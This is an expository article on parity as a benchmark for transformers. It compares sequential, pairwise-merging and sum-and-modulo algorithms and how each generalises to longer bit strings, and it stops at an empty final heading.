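# Parity as a test task for transformers: sequential and sum-and-modulo algorithms and how each generalises to longer inputs

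## What parity is and why it is used to test transformers

Parity is a function on strings of bits that returns 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The string 01101 contains three ones, so its parity is 1. Changing the last bit to 0 leaves two ones, so the parity becomes 0. If a string $x_1 x_2 \dots x_n$ of length $n$ contains $k$ ones, its parity is $k \bmod 2$, the remainder when $k$ is divided by 2. Equivalently, parity is $x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \dots \oplus x_n$, where $\oplus$ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Some papers label even strings 1 instead, or write the bits as $+1$ and $-1$ so that parity becomes a product, but the problem is the same.

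The two formulas correspond to two algorithms. The sequential algorithm updates a running parity bit position by position, while the sum-and-modulo algorithm counts all the ones at once and then takes the count modulo 2. Both are correct on every string if carried out exactly. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, could in principle use either, and the difference matters when a network trained on short strings receives longer ones. Answering correctly on inputs longer than any in the training set is called length generalisation, and parity is one of the standard tasks for measuring it.

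### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are words or pieces of words in language, and can be single bits in a parity experiment. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers then rewrites these vectors, keeping one per position. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the theory, gives the standard definition, in which each layer has two steps.

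Attention is the step that moves information between positions. For position $i$ the layer computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every position $j$ from the two vectors involved. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and takes a weighted average:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a linear transformation of the vector at position $j$. If one score is far above the rest, the average is close to a copy of a single position. If all the scores are equal, it is the plain mean of all positions. On 01101, with each bit as its own value, the plain mean is 3/5, and in general it is $k/n$. This is an average and not a sum, so the same three ones in a string of ten bits give 3/10. Most transformers run several attention operations side by side in each layer, known as heads.

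After attention, the layer applies the MLP, a small feedforward network, to each position separately, with the same parameters at every position. The MLP's output at each position therefore depends only on the vector there after the attention step. The layer adds the outputs of attention and the MLP to the existing vectors, and most designs also rescale the vectors to a standard size, which is called layer normalisation.

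Attention over the whole string ignores the order of its input unless position information is added, because the scores depend only on what the vectors contain. Designers add this information in one of two ways. Absolute positions give each place in the sequence its own code, so the vector for the 35th bit is marked as 35th. Relative positions make the score depend on the distance between two places, such as "one step to the left". The choice affects how the network handles longer inputs. If it has to learn its absolute codes and no training string has more than 20 bits, the code for position 35 is never trained, whereas "one step to the left" occurs in every string of two or more bits.

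A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a four-layer transformer applies four rounds of attention and MLP whether the string has ten bits or ten thousand. A longer input gives it more positions to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. Recurrent networks, the older design that transformers largely replaced, read one token at a time and update an internal memory after each, so they take as many steps as there are tokens.

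### Why researchers settled on parity

Researchers use parity partly because test data are easy to produce. One line of code labels any string correctly, and there are more than a trillion strings of 40 bits, so data never run out and a network cannot have memorised the test set. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) note that collections of formal proofs and worked mathematics problems contain few long examples, which is why it would be useful for models to extrapolate from short ones. They chose parity because it isolates this ability without subtleties peculiar to one domain. When a model gets a longer bit string wrong, an ambiguous question or a missing fact cannot be the cause.

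Parity also needs almost no memory. A machine with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", can compute it by switching state at every one and keeping the same state at every zero. Hahn observed in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) that even simple recurrent networks can do this. They also learn to do it in practice. In the experiments in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020), LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, scored 100% on both ranges of lengths tested, while transformers did not. This contrast is a large part of what made parity interesting, because the task is too simple for its complexity to explain the transformers' difficulty. The difficulty points to the architecture, or to how training interacts with it.

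Hahn also picks parity because it is in some sense the simplest periodic regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise, and it is periodic if the machine must keep a count modulo some number to do so. A class of models that cannot compute parity can therefore recognise almost no periodic regular languages.

Then there is the fact that every bit counts. Take a uniformly random string and hide one bit. The parity of the visible bits is no help at all, since the hidden bit is equally likely to leave it alone or flip it, and the best possible guess is right half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, state the general version. Write $\chi_S(x)$ for the parity of the bits in a set of positions $S$, with outputs $+1$ and $-1$. For uniformly random $x$,

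$$\mathbb{E}\left[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_{S'}(x)\right] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S' = S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When ones and zeros are equally common, the parity of a wrong set of positions has zero correlation with the right answer, even if the set misses only one relevant bit. Accuracy well above 50% is therefore good evidence that the network uses all the bits. On most tasks, a network can do well using only some of the input. For example, two thirds of a string is usually enough to tell whether ones outnumber zeros. Parity also becomes easier to guess when ones are rare. If only one bit in ten is a one, ignoring one bit still gives the right answer nine times out of ten.

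### Parity in circuit theory and early neural networks

Parity was used to test shallow parallel computation long before transformers existed. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied perceptrons, networks in which a set of feature detectors feeds a single weighted vote. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one detector is connected to all the inputs, so no number of detectors that each cover a small patch of the input is enough.

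In the early 1980s, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved the best-known result, that no family of circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute parity with constant depth and polynomial size as $n$ grows. Depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, size is the number of gates, and each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. The obvious shallow circuit has one AND gate for each string of odd parity and an OR gate over them all, but it is too large because it needs $2^{n-1}$ AND gates.

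Furst and his co-authors proved their result by fixing some of the inputs at random. An OR gate outputs 1 if any of its inputs is 1, and an AND gate outputs 0 if any of its inputs is 0, so the fixed inputs determine most of the large gates, and a small, shallow circuit then depends on only a few of the free inputs. Parity still depends on every free input, however many others are fixed, because it equals either the parity of the free inputs or the opposite.

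Transformers also have constant depth, and Hahn adapted the method to those with hard attention, a simplified form in which each head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position. He showed that, for any such transformer, a small fraction of the input bits can be fixed so that the output depends on at most a constant number of the others, however long the string. Therefore, no hard-attention transformer can compute parity for every input length.

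Real transformers use softmax attention, which can average over the whole string, so the circuit result no longer settles whether they can compute parity. AC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. Adding majority gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1, gives the larger class TC⁰, which does contain parity. With some extra constant inputs, a majority gate can test whether the string has at least $j$ ones, for any chosen $j$, and the number of ones $k$ is odd exactly when, for some odd $j$, the string has at least $j$ ones but not $j+1$. Strobl and colleagues tentatively place softmax transformers between AC⁰ and TC⁰. Parity thus separates the weaker idealisations of a transformer from the stronger ones, which explains much of its popularity among theorists.

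### Average sensitivity

The observation that every bit counts has a standard numerical form. The sensitivity of a function $f$ at an input $x$ is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the output. The average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs of a given length:

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} \#\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x \text{ with bit } i \text{ flipped}) \,\}.$$

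Parity and the function that returns the first bit are two of the usual reference points for average sensitivity, for instance in Hahn and Rofin (2024), *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity has an average sensitivity of $n$, the highest possible value. The first-bit function changes only when the first bit is flipped, so its average sensitivity is 1 at every length.

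Majority, which returns 1 when more than half of the bits are ones, has an average sensitivity of order $\sqrt{n}$, between that of parity and that of the first bit. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) explain why in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*. A single flip can change the outcome only when the string is within one bit of changing sides. About $1/\sqrt{n}$ of all strings are that close, and in each of them flipping any one of roughly half the bits changes the outcome, so the average over all strings is of order $\sqrt{n}$. For strings of 5 bits, the average sensitivities are 5 for parity, 1.875 for majority and 1 for the first bit. For 101 bits, they are 101, about 8, and 1. A function chosen at random has an average sensitivity of around $n/2$, half that of parity.

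Majority is a useful control for parity because both functions depend only on the number of ones, and a network could start computing either by averaging the bits. But as the count rises from 0 to $n$, majority changes its output only once, while parity changes at every step. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) reports the hypothesis that this difference in sensitivity is why transformers learn majority efficiently and parity hardly at all. Sensitivity also limits what shallow transformers can express. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that the average sensitivity of any function a one-layer transformer computes grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$. This bound allows majority but rules out parity, at least for a single network that must work at every length.

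### Full parity and sparse parity

A good deal of the literature on "learning parity" is about something else. In sparse parity the label is the parity of a few fixed positions, say the 3rd, 17th, 20th and 31st bits of a 40-bit string, and the remaining bits are irrelevant. The learner does not know which positions count. (Papers often call this $k$-parity, where $k$ is the number of relevant positions and not, as here, the number of ones.)

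This makes it a search problem, with 91,390 ways to choose 4 positions out of 40. Because parities of different sets are uncorrelated, a choice with three of the four positions right scores no better than one with none right. Barak and colleagues nevertheless found that a variety of networks, including a simplified transformer, can learn small cases with up to 30 bits and 4 relevant positions through ordinary gradient training. The error typically stayed at chance level for a long time and then fell abruptly.

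Transformers are rather good at sparse parity. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, trained transformers and LSTMs on functions of a few bits, including sparse parities, with some incorrect training labels. The transformers generalised almost perfectly, while the LSTMs fitted the noise and did poorly on new strings. This ranking is the reverse of the one on full parity. Average sensitivity fits this pattern, since a function of four bits has an average sensitivity of at most 4, however long the string is. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) tested an intermediate case, parities over half of the input bits, and found that transformers coped well with noisy labels but struggled as the number of bits grew.

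In full parity every position is relevant, so a model doesn't have to find which bits matter. The difficulty is in carrying out a computation that involves all of them, and in doing so again when there are more. Each bit added to the string is another that the answer depends on, whereas in sparse parity the added bits make the relevant ones harder to find but leave the function unchanged. We can therefore infer little about one problem from results about the other. From here on, "parity" without a qualifier means the parity of all the bits.

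### Two meanings of "longer"

A longer bit string usually has more ones as well as more bits. Random 20-bit strings contain 10 ones on average, and random 40-bit strings contain 20. About 44% of random 40-bit strings have more than 20 ones, which is impossible in a 20-bit string. The range of counts seen in training is also narrower than the maximum length suggests, since only about one in a million random 20-bit strings is all ones. If a network trained on the shorter strings fails on the longer ones, the overall score is not enough to tell whether the extra positions or the larger number of ones caused the failure.

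The sequential algorithm processes a string one position at a time, so a longer string takes more steps, even if the added bits are all zeros. The sum-and-modulo algorithm counts the ones and takes the count modulo 2. It has to give the right answer for every possible count, but adding zeros doesn't change the count.

Two experimental designs separate the effect of string length from the effect of the number of ones. Anil and colleagues kept every string at exactly 30 bits and varied only the number of ones, training on strings with 10 to 20 ones and testing on strings with 1 to 30. Every position appears in training, so any failure outside the training range has to do with the count. In *ALTA*, a study built around a programming language that compiles into transformer weights, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) trained on strings of up to 20 bits and tested on strings of 21 to 40, but broke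 the accuracy down by length and by number of ones. A 35-bit string with 8 ones then tests new positions with a familiar count, while one with 28 ones tests new positions and a new count together. These cases cannot be distinguished when accuracy on random strings is reported only by length.

### The limits of a single synthetic task

Parity is a single, artificial and extreme function. Hahn connects it to language through repeated negation, since whether "not not not true" is true depends on the parity of the number of nots. But people rarely stack negations more than two or three deep, and Hahn calls the theoretical limitations surprising given how well transformers work in practice. Transformers are evidently useful despite their trouble with parity, so a poor score on it is weak evidence about how they handle ordinary text. Anil and colleagues paired parity with a task in which the model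 must follow the values of variables through a short program.

High sensitivity does not account for every failure on longer inputs. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) trained one-layer transformers on simple tasks at lengths up to 51 and tested them at ten times the training length. Accuracy was 100% on returning the first bit and about 83% on majority. It was only about 60%, not far above chance, on a task called index, where the input includes a pointer and the answer is the bit at that place. Only one bit of the string matters for any given pointer, so index is about as insensitive to its data bits as a function can be without ignoring them. Zhu and Chiang trace the failure to small errors in the attention scores, which grow with the position of the target until the model attends to the wrong place.

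Success on parity also doesn't show that a transformer can track a changing state in general, because it may have found the answer by counting. Counting works because the order of the bits doesn't affect the answer, but many state-tracking problems offer no such shortcut. Strobl and colleagues discuss the example of composing a long sequence of rearrangements of five objects and deciding whether every object ends up back where it started. A finite-state machine handles this as easily as parity, using 120 states instead of two. But order matters in this problem, and no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can solve it, even with majority gates, unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different are the same.

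## The sequential algorithm: updating one running parity bit

The sequential algorithm stores a single bit, the running parity, which is the parity of the bits read so far. Write $p_t$ for the running parity after $t$ bits. Before the first bit there are no ones, so $p_0 = 0$, and each new bit changes the running parity by one exclusive-or:

$$p_t = p_{t-1} \oplus x_t.$$

On the string 01101 the running parity takes the values 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and the last value is the answer. The recurrence is the two-state machine from the previous section written as a formula. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, call this machine the parity counter and compare it to a coin turned over at every 1.

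A recurrent network can apply the formula directly, one bit per step. A transformer has no such steps along the string, but it does have layers, and Liu and colleagues point out that $T$ layers are enough to run any machine of this kind on $T$ inputs, with layer $t$ making the $t$-th update. (A language model can also write the running parity out as text, one token at a time, which is a different way of getting sequential steps.)

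### One update per layer

A layer updates all positions at once, which complicates the sequential algorithm. Suppose every position starts with its own bit, and each layer replaces each position's value with the exclusive-or of that value and its left neighbour's. After one layer, the second position holds $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which is correct, but the third holds $x_2 \oplus x_3$. After two layers, the third holds $(x_1 \oplus x_2) \oplus (x_2 \oplus x_3) = x_1 \oplus x_3$. $x_2$ was included twice and cancelled because the third position made its first update before the second held its running parity.

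Shaw and colleagues deal with this by adding a flag. In both of the sequential programs they wrote in ALTA, each position holds a parity bit, which starts out as the input bit, and a "done" bit. In the simpler program, only the first position starts out done. Every layer then performs the same two operations:

1. Two attention heads copy the left neighbour's parity bit and done bit.
2. The MLP checks whether the neighbour is done and the current position is not. If so, it replaces the parity bit with the exclusive-or of the two parity bits and marks the position as done. Otherwise it leaves both bits alone.

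For the input 1, 0, 1 the computation takes two layers:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 (done) | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1 (done) | 1 (done) | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1 (done) | 1 (done) | 0 (done) |

In layer 1, the second position computes $1 \oplus 0 = 1$. The third position also copies its neighbour's values, but the neighbour is not yet done, so nothing changes. In layer 2, the neighbour is done and the third position computes $1 \oplus 1 = 0$. The outputs 1, 1, 0 are the running parities, and the final 0 is correct because the string has two ones.

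The MLP needs seven rules for this. Two update the parity bit when the neighbour's parity is 1, changing 0 to 1 or 1 to 0. When the neighbour's parity is 0, the exclusive-or changes nothing, so no rule is needed. A third rule sets the done bit. The other four erase the values that the attention heads have just copied, one for each possible value of each copied bit. Without the erasing rules, the next layer's copies would be added to the old ones.

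Each rule uses one hidden unit in the MLP. For example, a rule that turns a 1 into a 0 has four conditions: this position is not done, its neighbour is done, the neighbour's parity is 1, and this position's parity is 1. The hidden unit adds 1 for each condition that holds, subtracts 3, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, so its value is 1 when all four conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The unit's output weights then replace the old parity value in the vector with the new one.

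### Finding the left neighbour

The two programs use the same update but find the left neighbour in different ways. The Sequential (Absolute) program gives every position two labels, its own index and the index of the position to its left. Position 7, for example, has the labels 7 and 6. An attention head gives a score of 100 when one position's "left" label matches another position's index, and 0 otherwise. After the softmax, the matching position has more than $10^{43}$ times the weight of any other, so the weighted average is effectively a copy of the value at that position.

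The labels come from a table with one row per position, and the programmer must set the number of rows before compiling. If the table has 20 rows, a 21st position has no labels, so the attention heads have nothing to match there. The update rule would still be correct at that position, but it would not receive its inputs.

The Sequential (Relative) program has no position labels. Each of its two heads has a built-in bias that lets it attend only to the position immediately to the left of the current one. Since no label marks the first position, the program puts a START token in front of the string, with parity 0 and the done bit already set. The first bit then waits for START just as the second waits for the first.

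This adds one layer. The absolute program needs $N-1$ layers for $N$ bits, because the first bit is done from the outset, while the relative program needs $N$ layers for $N$ bits plus START. Shaw and colleagues give $N-1$ for the relative program too, which is correct if $N$ counts the START token.

Nothing in the relative program refers to the length of the string or the number of ones. The vector at each position needs to store only the position's own parity and done bits and copies of its left neighbour's. These four bits have 16 combinations, of which four never occur after START, since no position can be done before its left neighbour. Three-bit strings produce all the other 12. A thousand-bit string takes more layers, but the MLP never receives a combination that is absent from three-bit strings. No quantity grows with the input either, so the program doesn't need more numerical precision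 on longer strings. Of the three parity programs in the study, only the relative program still worked at every length after Shaw and colleagues removed whatever the short training strings never used.

### Repeating the layer and knowing when to stop

Every layer does the same thing, so the compiler produces the weights of a single layer and the network reuses them in every layer. This is called weight sharing. A standard transformer has separate weights for each layer, so each layer would need its own copy of the seven rules.

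The number of repetitions can depend on the input. ALTA takes its halting rule from the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that repeats one layer a variable number of times, and the parity programs stop when every position is done. Extra repetitions don't change the result, because the rules can change a parity bit only at a position that isn't done. Running the three-bit example for 50 layers would still give 1, 1, 0.

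The program is small but slow. On 1,000 bits, the relative version runs about 1,000 layers. Each layer processes every position although only one needs updating, so the MLP is applied about a million times for a thousand useful steps. A recurrent network would need only a thousand steps.

### Merging neighbouring blocks in pairs

The running parity doesn't have to travel one position at a time. Exclusive-or is associative, meaning that the grouping makes no difference:

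$$((x_1 \oplus x_2) \oplus x_3) \oplus x_4 = (x_1 \oplus x_2) \oplus (x_3 \oplus x_4).$$

A network can therefore compute the parities of neighbouring pairs at the same time, merge them into parities of blocks of four, then eight, and so on. Liu and colleagues use a version that also produces the running parity at every position. In layer $l$, each position combines its value with the value $2^{l-1}$ places to the left, or keeps what it has if there is no such place. With the bits 10110101, this gives:

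| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 (1 place back) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 2 (2 places back) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 3 (4 places back) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows how the blocks merge. After layer 1, position 8 holds the parity of bits 7 and 8, and position 6 holds the parity of bits 5 and 6. Layer 2 combines these, so position 8 then holds the parity of bits 5 to 8. Layer 3 adds the parity of the first four bits from position 4, giving 1, the correct parity for a string with five ones. No done flag is necessary because the two blocks being merged are always adjacent and no bit is counted twice.

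This takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers (the base-2 logarithm of the length, rounded up), which is 3 layers for 8 bits, 10 for 1,000 and 20 for a million. The same method works for any finite-state machine if the network merges state changes instead of states. For parity, the state changes are "switch" for a one and "stay" for a zero, and two switches in a row merge into a stay.

This faster construction needs different weights in each layer, because a layer that looks 4 places back differs from one that looks 8 places back. The weights also depend on the maximum length, and doubling that length requires another layer with its own weights. Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning And Natural Language Length Extrapolation*, avoid this by putting the distance into a fixed attention mask, which spreads out from layer to layer while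 the learned weights stay the same. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that the merging needs very little precision. One head per layer and weights of −1, 0 and 1 are enough, though the vectors must grow slowly with the maximum length to hold the positions in binary.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that one fixed set of weights can do pairwise merging at every input length, without a changing mask. Their network repeats a block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times and then applies nine final layers. All positions start out active. In each round, every active position merges its value with that of the previous active position, however far away that is, and then every second active position becomes inactive. The same weights work in every round because the rule is always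 to look at the previous active position, rather than a set number of places back that would change each round. This method needs fewer layers than the one-step-at-a-time program only from around 60 bits, but at 1,000 bits it needs 89 layers instead of 1,000.

To decide which positions drop out, the network counts the active positions up to each point and checks whether the count is even, which takes one layer for the count and seven for the remainder. This check is itself a parity problem, which the network solves by counting. For parity alone, the same layers could count the ones directly, and the merging would be unnecessary. The proof is meant for machines for which the order of the inputs matters.

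Trained networks seem to use pairwise merging on such problems. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow objects through a series of rearrangements. If the models updated the arrangement one step per layer, the share of positions with a finished answer should rise linearly with depth. If they merged in pairs, it should double at each layer. Li, Guo and Andreas found that the models merged in pairs, and found no evidence of the step-by-step method. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. This evidence does not carry over to parity, where plain counting gives the full answer.

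### A fixed number of layers

If the relative program can run only $L$ layers, it is correct on every string of up to $L$ bits. On a string of $L+1$ bits, the last position is never updated and still holds its input bit, so the network returns the last bit of the string. On random strings this is right half the time, so accuracy drops from 100% to chance when the string grows by one bit. The drop depends on the string's length, not on the number of ones.

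Pairwise merging fails in the same way, but on longer inputs. After $L$ layers the last position holds the parity of the last $2^L$ bits, and earlier bits have no effect on it. Merrill and Sabharwal use the layer count to work out how long an input a transformer of a given depth can handle. If the layers may have different weights, their construction needs $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers for an input of $n$ tokens, so 32 layers are enough for 64 tokens and 80 layers for 262,144. A fixed depth is therefore hardly a restriction for many practical purposes.

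They also trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track rearrangements of five objects. Doubling the length that the networks could handle took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the construction. Widening the vectors helped far less. With six layers, doubling the width extended the usable length by only about seven items. In models that repeat their layers, depth can vary with the input. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that when such models are trained on parity, their answers stay uncertain for more repetitions on longer strings.

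Unlike the five-object problem, parity does not need more layers for longer strings. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that the minimum number of layers for parity is two, and they construct a four-layer transformer that computes it using softmax attention and position codes that do not depend on the input length. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot handle every length by passing the running parity along the string or merging parities in pairs, but it could still count all the ones at once.

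## The sum-and-modulo algorithm: counting the ones, then taking the remainder

The sum-and-modulo algorithm uses the facts that a single attention head can attend to every bit of a string in one step and that parity does not depend on the order of the bits. An attention head finds the number of ones $k$, and the MLP maps $k$ to odd or even. Shaw and colleagues wrote this algorithm as the third of their ALTA programs, called Sum + Modulo.

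The program is appealing because it is fast. It needs only one layer, which processes all positions in parallel, whereas both sequential methods need more layers as the string grows. It also uses no position labels, so it cannot run out of them on longer strings.

### The program step by step

The program puts a START token in front of the string as a fixed unit against which the head measures the number of ones. In the relative sequential program, START marked where to begin.

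1. The head gives equal weight to START and to every 1, and practically none to the zeros.
2. Each token has a value, which is 1 for START and 0 for everything else. The head averages these values over the $k+1$ tokens it has selected. Only one of them has the value 1, so the result is $x = 1/(k+1)$.
3. The MLP recovers the count as $k = \text{round}(1/x) - 1$ and returns 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even.

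For the string 1011, the head does the following:

| Token | START | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted average is $x = 0.25$, so $1/x = 4$ and $k = 3$. Since $k$ is odd, the output is 1. A string with no ones gives $x = 1$ and $k = 0$. Every position computes the same $x$, and the program takes its answer from the last position.

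### Why the head returns an average

The algorithm must get $k$ from $1/(k+1)$ because attention returns an average, not a sum. Without START, averaging over the ones alone would give the same result however many there were, and averaging over the whole string gives $k/n$, which is 1/2 for both 10 and 1100. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) gives this pair as an example of what attention loses when it has neither position codes nor a causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones.

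START restores the missing information because there is always exactly one of it. Its share of the attention falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 as ones are added, so the count can be worked out from that share. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) uses the same trick, with one head that stores $k/n$ and, with the help of a special first token, $1/n$.

Attention without the softmax would make counting easier. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) analyse a one-layer model that counts the spaces in a text. If the model adds up its inputs without dividing by the total attention weight, each space changes the result by the same amount, and one fixed set of parameters counts exactly at all lengths. They also cite an experiment by Ouellette and colleagues (2023) in which a small network without softmax or layer normalisation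 counted correctly on inputs larger than those in training.

### Neighbouring counts become hard to tell apart

The values of $x$ for successive counts crowd together towards 0. The gap between neighbours is

$$\frac{1}{k+1} - \frac{1}{k+2} = \frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)},$$

which shrinks roughly with the square of the count:

| Number of ones $k$ | $x$ | Gap to the next count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
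| 20 | 0.048 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.000001 |

Neighbouring counts always have opposite parities, so an error of half the gap between their values is enough to make the answer wrong. At 20 ones, that is an error of about 0.001. Rounding alone causes such errors once the count is large enough. The 16-bit number format bfloat16, which is common in neural networks, keeps eight significant binary digits and rounds 1/190 and 1/191 to the same number, so the MLP would receive identical inputs for strings with 189 and 190 ones.

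Small errors in the attention weights produce wrong counts sooner. If each 1 gets 1% more weight than START, then $1/x - 1$ equals $1.01k$ instead of $k$, and at around 50 ones the result rounds to the wrong integer. Zeros can also add to the count. A zero whose score is 7 below START's still has about 0.1% of START's weight, so about 550 such zeros raise the apparent count by a half. This error grows with the length of the string even when the number of ones stays the same. Compiled ALTA networks avoid it because their score difference of 100 leaves the zeros practically no weight. A trained network has to learn its scores, and the difference may be much smaller.

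Giving START more weight makes large counts easier to tell apart. If START weighs as much as $\gamma$ ones, the head returns $\gamma/(\gamma+k)$, and with $\gamma = 20$ the gap between the outputs for 20 and 21 ones widens from 0.002 to 0.012. But no single $\gamma$ is best for every count. Shaffy and colleagues study how the space-counting model can recover the count by rounding a plain weighted sum, for inputs of up to $L$ tokens. This requires each extra space to change the head's output by nearly the same amount, which their construction achieves with a $\gamma$ of order $L^2$. The changes are then tiny, and the sum has to magnify them. Shaffy and colleagues prove that some of the model's vectors must grow in proportion to $L$ (or to $L^{3/4}$, if layer normalisation with learned scaling follows the attention). The vectors can stay bounded if the model has a separate output vector for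 every possible count, but then the number of output vectors grows with $L$.

### The remainder comes from a table

The compiled network looks up the parity instead of performing the division, rounding and remainder written in the program. The programmer lists the values that $x$ can take, and the compiler works out the parity for each one in advance. The first two layers of the MLP match $x$ to the nearest value on the list, and the last two look up its parity. If a string has more ones than the list covers, the network matches it to the last entry and returns the parity of the largest listed count.

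For strings with up to 20 ones, the table needs 31 rules. This total would be explained if the parity bit starts at 0, ten rules set it to 1 for the odd counts from 1 to 19, and 21 rules erase the attention result, one for each count from 0 to 20. Strings with up to 1,000 ones would then need 1,501 rules. The sequential program with relative positions has seven rules at every length, so Sum + Modulo uses fewer layers but needs a wider MLP.

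Learning the table from a single number also seems awkward. When Shaw and colleagues trained an MLP to reproduce the program's steps, they changed the program to give the MLP the count as a category, with a separate input for each possible value. They had found this easier for the MLP to learn from than the number itself.

The table is much older than transformers. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) used parity to demonstrate backpropagation, on strings of two to eight bits. Their networks had one hidden layer. After training, the first hidden unit switched on if at least one input was 1, the second if at least two were, and so on. The weights from the hidden units to the output alternated between $+1$ and $-1$. For 1011, the first three hidden units are on and the output receives $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$, meaning odd. With four ones, it would receive $1 - 1 + 1 - 1 = 0$, meaning even.

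The four-bit network whose solution Rumelhart and colleagues print differs from this idealised form. It counts the zeros instead, which works equally well when the length is fixed. Training took 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 possible strings. They note that parity of $N$ bits requires at least $N$ hidden units in this type of network, one for each possible count above zero. The question of longer strings did not arise, because the network had a fixed number of inputs and was trained on every possible string.

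### Why a fixed MLP cannot alternate forever

An MLP with the usual activation function, ReLU, cannot replace the table by calculating the remainder for unlimited counts. ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. As a function of a single number $x$, a hidden unit is therefore flat on one side of a threshold and a sloping straight line on the other. The sum of $w$ such units has a graph with at most $w$ bends, and so at most $w+1$ straight pieces.

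Let a positive output mean odd and a negative one mean even. As the count goes from 0 to $K$, the output has to change sign $K$ times. Each straight piece can cross zero only once, so $w + 1 \geq K$, where $w$ is the number of hidden units. With ten hidden units, the network can be right for every count up to at most 11.

A deeper network can produce the same number of pieces with fewer units. Each further layer of $w$ units can multiply the number of pieces by up to $w+1$, so two layers of ten units allow up to 121 pieces. But any fixed network still has finitely many. Since $x = 1/(k+1)$ approaches 0 as $k$ grows, all sufficiently large counts fall on the piece next to 0, where the sign changes at most once, so beyond some count the network always gives the same answer. This agrees with Kozachinskiy and colleagues' sensitivity bound for one-layer transformers.

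Recovering $k$ from $x$ also takes pieces. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) state in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that a ReLU MLP needs a width proportional to the input length to invert $1/x$ precisely enough to distinguish counts. But if an error of about one half is acceptable, about $\sqrt{n}$ straight pieces are enough to follow the curve. For parity, the alternation needs more pieces than this, about one per count.

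The problem remains even when the count is exact. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer that receive the true number of occurrences of each symbol and must return a sum modulo $p$. The paper proves that a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) needs at least $(m-p)/(p+2)$ hidden units for $m$ symbols, which is 250 units for parity of 1,000 bits. Such a network also cannot be correct on all strings of two different lengths if one length is odd and the other even. For example, the counts for 111 are 1.5 times those for 11, and without bias terms the outputs scale by the same factor. The same answer therefore scores highest for both strings, although their parities differ.

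Sine units avoid this problem because a sine wave repeats forever. Huang and Li show that two of them, with bias terms, are enough for all lengths. They also trained networks on seven lengths between 2 and 19 and tested them on lengths up to 811. Given enough training data, the sine networks remained almost perfect, while the ReLU networks fell to chance accuracy. The sine networks received the counts themselves. This helped because a sine unit applied directly to $x$, which stays between 0 and 1, can rise and fall only a limited number of times.

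### Counting beyond the trained range

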